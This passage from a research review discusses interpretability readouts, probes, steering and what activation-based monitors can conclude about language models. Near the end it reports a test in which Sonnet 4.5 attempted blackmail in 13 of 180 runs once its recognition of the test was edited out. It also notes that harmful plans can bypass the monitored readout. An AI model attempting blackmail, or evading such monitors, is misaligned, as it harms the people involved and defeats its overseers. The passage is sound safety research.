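Gurnee and colleagues also tested which tasks depend on the readable content by removing it. At every position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest deletion, accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammaticality and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected. Translation, summarisation and sonnet writing got much worse, with the edited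 Sonnet 4.5 scoring well below an unedited Haiku 4.5.

The researchers say they can't predict this division for an arbitrary task. The deletion hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The written steps apparently replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to hold internally, so a monitor needs to read the text as well as the activations.

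### Similar readouts with very different effects

Even if the presence of a concept doesn't prove use, a stronger reading might still indicate greater use. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested this mainly on Qwen3.6-27B, with five types of prompt that share an identical context. The context is a table assigning letters to four languages, followed by a short passage. Only the instruction differs, as in this example with a Japanese passage:

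| Prompt type | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Write the next sentence | A suitable sentence |
| Report | Name the passage's language | Japanese |
| Flexible | Give the letter for the passage's language | K |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | No |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its letter | V |

The lens's output depended strongly on what the task required. At layer 41, the passage's language ranked about 3,000 times higher for flexible prompts than for control prompts, though the model answered 94% of each correctly. Looking up a letter in the table doesn't explain the whole difference, because in all four models tested, the language was also more visible in flexible prompts than in supplied ones.

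A single linear probe, by contrast, could identify the language whether or not the task needed it, even when the question was about punctuation. Mazaheri trained the probe on the automatic, report, flexible and control prompts together and tested it on new passages. With twenty possible languages, its accuracy ranged from 57.5% on control prompts to 80.8% on report prompts, while the same procedure with shuffled labels reached 9%.

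Where the lens did show the language, attention had mostly moved it there from other positions. To trace this, Mazaheri copied activations from a run on a passage in another language. Copying the residual stream at layer 39 transferred at least 17 times as much readable content as copying at any layer below the middle layers where the effect was concentrated. The transfer was about seven times as concentrated for flexible prompts as for control prompts.

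One can use the same copying method to compare a change in the readout with a change in the answer. If the donor's language takes effect, the model should pick the letter that its own table assigns to that language. At layer 39, Mazaheri separately copied the whole residual stream, the output of the attention block, and the contribution of a single attention head.

Copying the full residual stream, the attention output or the single head raised the donor's language in the readout by similar amounts. The language ranked between 43 and 68 times higher, and the shifts were within 12% of one another on a logarithmic scale of rank. Their effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. The full residual stream moved the margin in favour of the predicted letter by 2.56, and the other two copies moved it by 0.44 and 0.35. The model switched to that letter in 29 of 80 pairs with the residual stream, in one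 with the attention output and in none with the single head.

Copying the residual stream also transfers everything else the model has computed about the donor passage, so its larger effect is unsurprising. But the lens readouts hardly reflected this difference, and someone comparing only the readouts would have judged the three copies almost equivalent. The comparison used one layer of one model and one assignment of donors to prompts, so the factor of 7.4 may not hold elsewhere.

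The model did use the readable direction, however. When Mazaheri removed the lens direction for the donor's language from the copied residual stream, the rate of predicted answers fell by a third to nearly a half, depending on how the experiment paired the passages. Removing the same amount along a random direction had almost no effect. Still, the size of the lens reading was a poor measure of how much the model used the direction.

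Several choices in such an experiment can create or hide a result:

- **Printed labels.** A table that includes "Spanish" naturally belongs in the flexible prompt alone. When Mazaheri left it out of the other prompts, the difference in visibility grew from 0.089 to 0.113, an inflation of 26% that came from printing the answer.
- **Percentile ranks.** In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, ranks 1 and 25 differ by only 0.0001 on a percentile scale. In one control prompt, a percentile of 0.9953 meant that the language was in 1,155th place, behind words such as "sentence". The 17-fold concentration also disappeared on this scale, where the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7 and compatible with no difference.
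- **The choice of donors.** In a related task, between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects, depending on which prompts supplied the copied activations. Only 14 did so under all four pairings.

The length of a lens vector is no better as a measure of use. Mazaheri shows how to construct a network that computes the same function but has the activations at each layer multiplied by any positive number $a_\ell$. The lens matrix $J_\ell$ then becomes $(a_{L-1}/a_\ell)J_\ell$, where $L-1$ is the last layer. Multiplying one layer's activations by 2 halves the length of its lens vectors without changing any output or readout. Comparing these lengths between layers therefore can't show which layer matters more.

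### Directions that are readable early and steer poorly

A readable direction may also become useful to the model as training progresses. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. By step 1,000, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' answers took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint.

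Steering along the probe's direction hardly ever worked, even in fully trained models. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, it had no more effect than steering by the same amount along random directions. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It worked only in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and no longer worked there by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, chance would produce about two exceptions, so this one success is weak evidence that steering had an effect.

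The paper's subtitle describes representations that become readable before they become causal. The data support the early readability much better than any later causal role, since no model had a clearly effective direction at the end of training. However, Xun tested only directions fitted for reading, and the models did become more accurate, so they may have been using the same variable along a different direction.

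The test also cannot rule out very small effects. No unit-strength edit changed the answer margin by more than 0.016, which is below the noise level of about 0.03 in the two largest models. The results still rule out an effect large enough for practical control. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found smaller differences in the same direction, and it counted as weak under the rules Xun had set in advance.

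Xun concludes that a probe can be excellent at detecting a state and still be useless for controlling it. So if a safety plan proposes to detect a dangerous state with a probe and then suppress it along the same direction, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the suppression will work.

### Who did what to whom

A list of words can be accurate and still leave out how the words are related. "Deceive", "user" and "plan" could appear in the list for a model that plans to deceive the user, and also for one that suspects the user of planning to deceive it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats its contents as a collection of separate concepts.

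In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space component of an activation still contains the missing relation. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted on whom independently of who was named first. They then trained linear probes to identify who acted on whom from different parts of the activation at the end of each sentence. Guessing would be right half the time.

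| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything except the J-space component | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

More flexible probes did not eliminate the gap. The comparison with the random subspace is slightly uneven, because its directions stay fixed while the 16 lens vectors change from sentence to sentence, which makes linear probing harder. The high scores also hold only for word pairs seen in training. A probe trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students did worse than chance on drivers and passengers, even when given the whole activation. The role information is therefore easy to extract for a known pair, but these probes had not learned a general direction for "the one who acts".

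The interventions gave less consistent results. On Gemma-3-12B, steering along a fitted role direction changed which person the model named as the one acting. But on all three models, the measure of role reassignment moved no more than it did with a direction for someone absent from the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues had planned a separate check that their swaps were strong enough to matter, and it failed on every model. The steering results are therefore weak evidence that the J-space plays no part in assigning roles.

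Deleting the ten most active lens vectors at the person's name reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but the model could still recall which person matched a description. Deleting a random subspace caused almost no loss in role accuracy, and the result held with three versions of the lens. Qwen showed no comparable damage. On Gemma-3-12B, the deletion also harmed recall, so that result is hard to interpret. In at least one model, then, readable content contributed to assigning roles, although the roles themselves were barely readable from it.

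### What a monitor can conclude

A reliable correlation is enough to raise an alarm, as with Google's probes for cyberattack requests. Explaining the model's behaviour or declaring the model safe requires stronger evidence.

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| This transcript deserves review | A readout with known rates of hits and false alarms on similar transcripts |
| The activation holds this concept | A readout that passes the checks for false positives |
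| The model used the concept for this answer | An edit in the same context that has the predicted effect, with controls |
| One concept or component matters more than another | Edits to both, compared by their effects on the answer |
| The model plans to deceive the user, not the other way round | A test that distinguishes the roles, followed by an edit to the role |
| The model is not considering something | More than an empty readout |

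The distinction matters for attempts to rate a model's safety from its activations. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) count safety-related words among the J-lens's top 100 tokens just before a model responds. Their main score is the probability that a dangerous prompt produces more of these words than a harmless prompt with alarming wording. This is a sensible test of whether a model distinguishes danger from alarming vocabulary, and it doesn't require the model to generate any text.

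The score can't show that a model refuses because of what it has recognised. Prosvirnin and colleagues point out that a model with a high score can still give a harmful answer, and they check the scores against actual responses. Mazaheri cites their method as one where researchers should intervene before drawing causal conclusions. A higher score is evidence that a model's recognition is clearer in the readout, but it isn't evidence that the model is better protected against misuse.

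In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues intervened in the same context as the readout. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", Sonnet 4.5's blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. This suggests that recognising the test restrained the model in some runs, though Nanda's objection about the edit's effect on its written reasoning applies. The model still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs, so the word "fictional" in the readout would have been a poor explanation of its good behaviour as a whole.

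Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts, but they do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring or that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. One reason is that practised computations, such as line breaking, can bypass the J-space, and training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it does the same. Another is that a plan's central concept may have no single-token name, in which case the readout may show only fragments or nothing recognisable.
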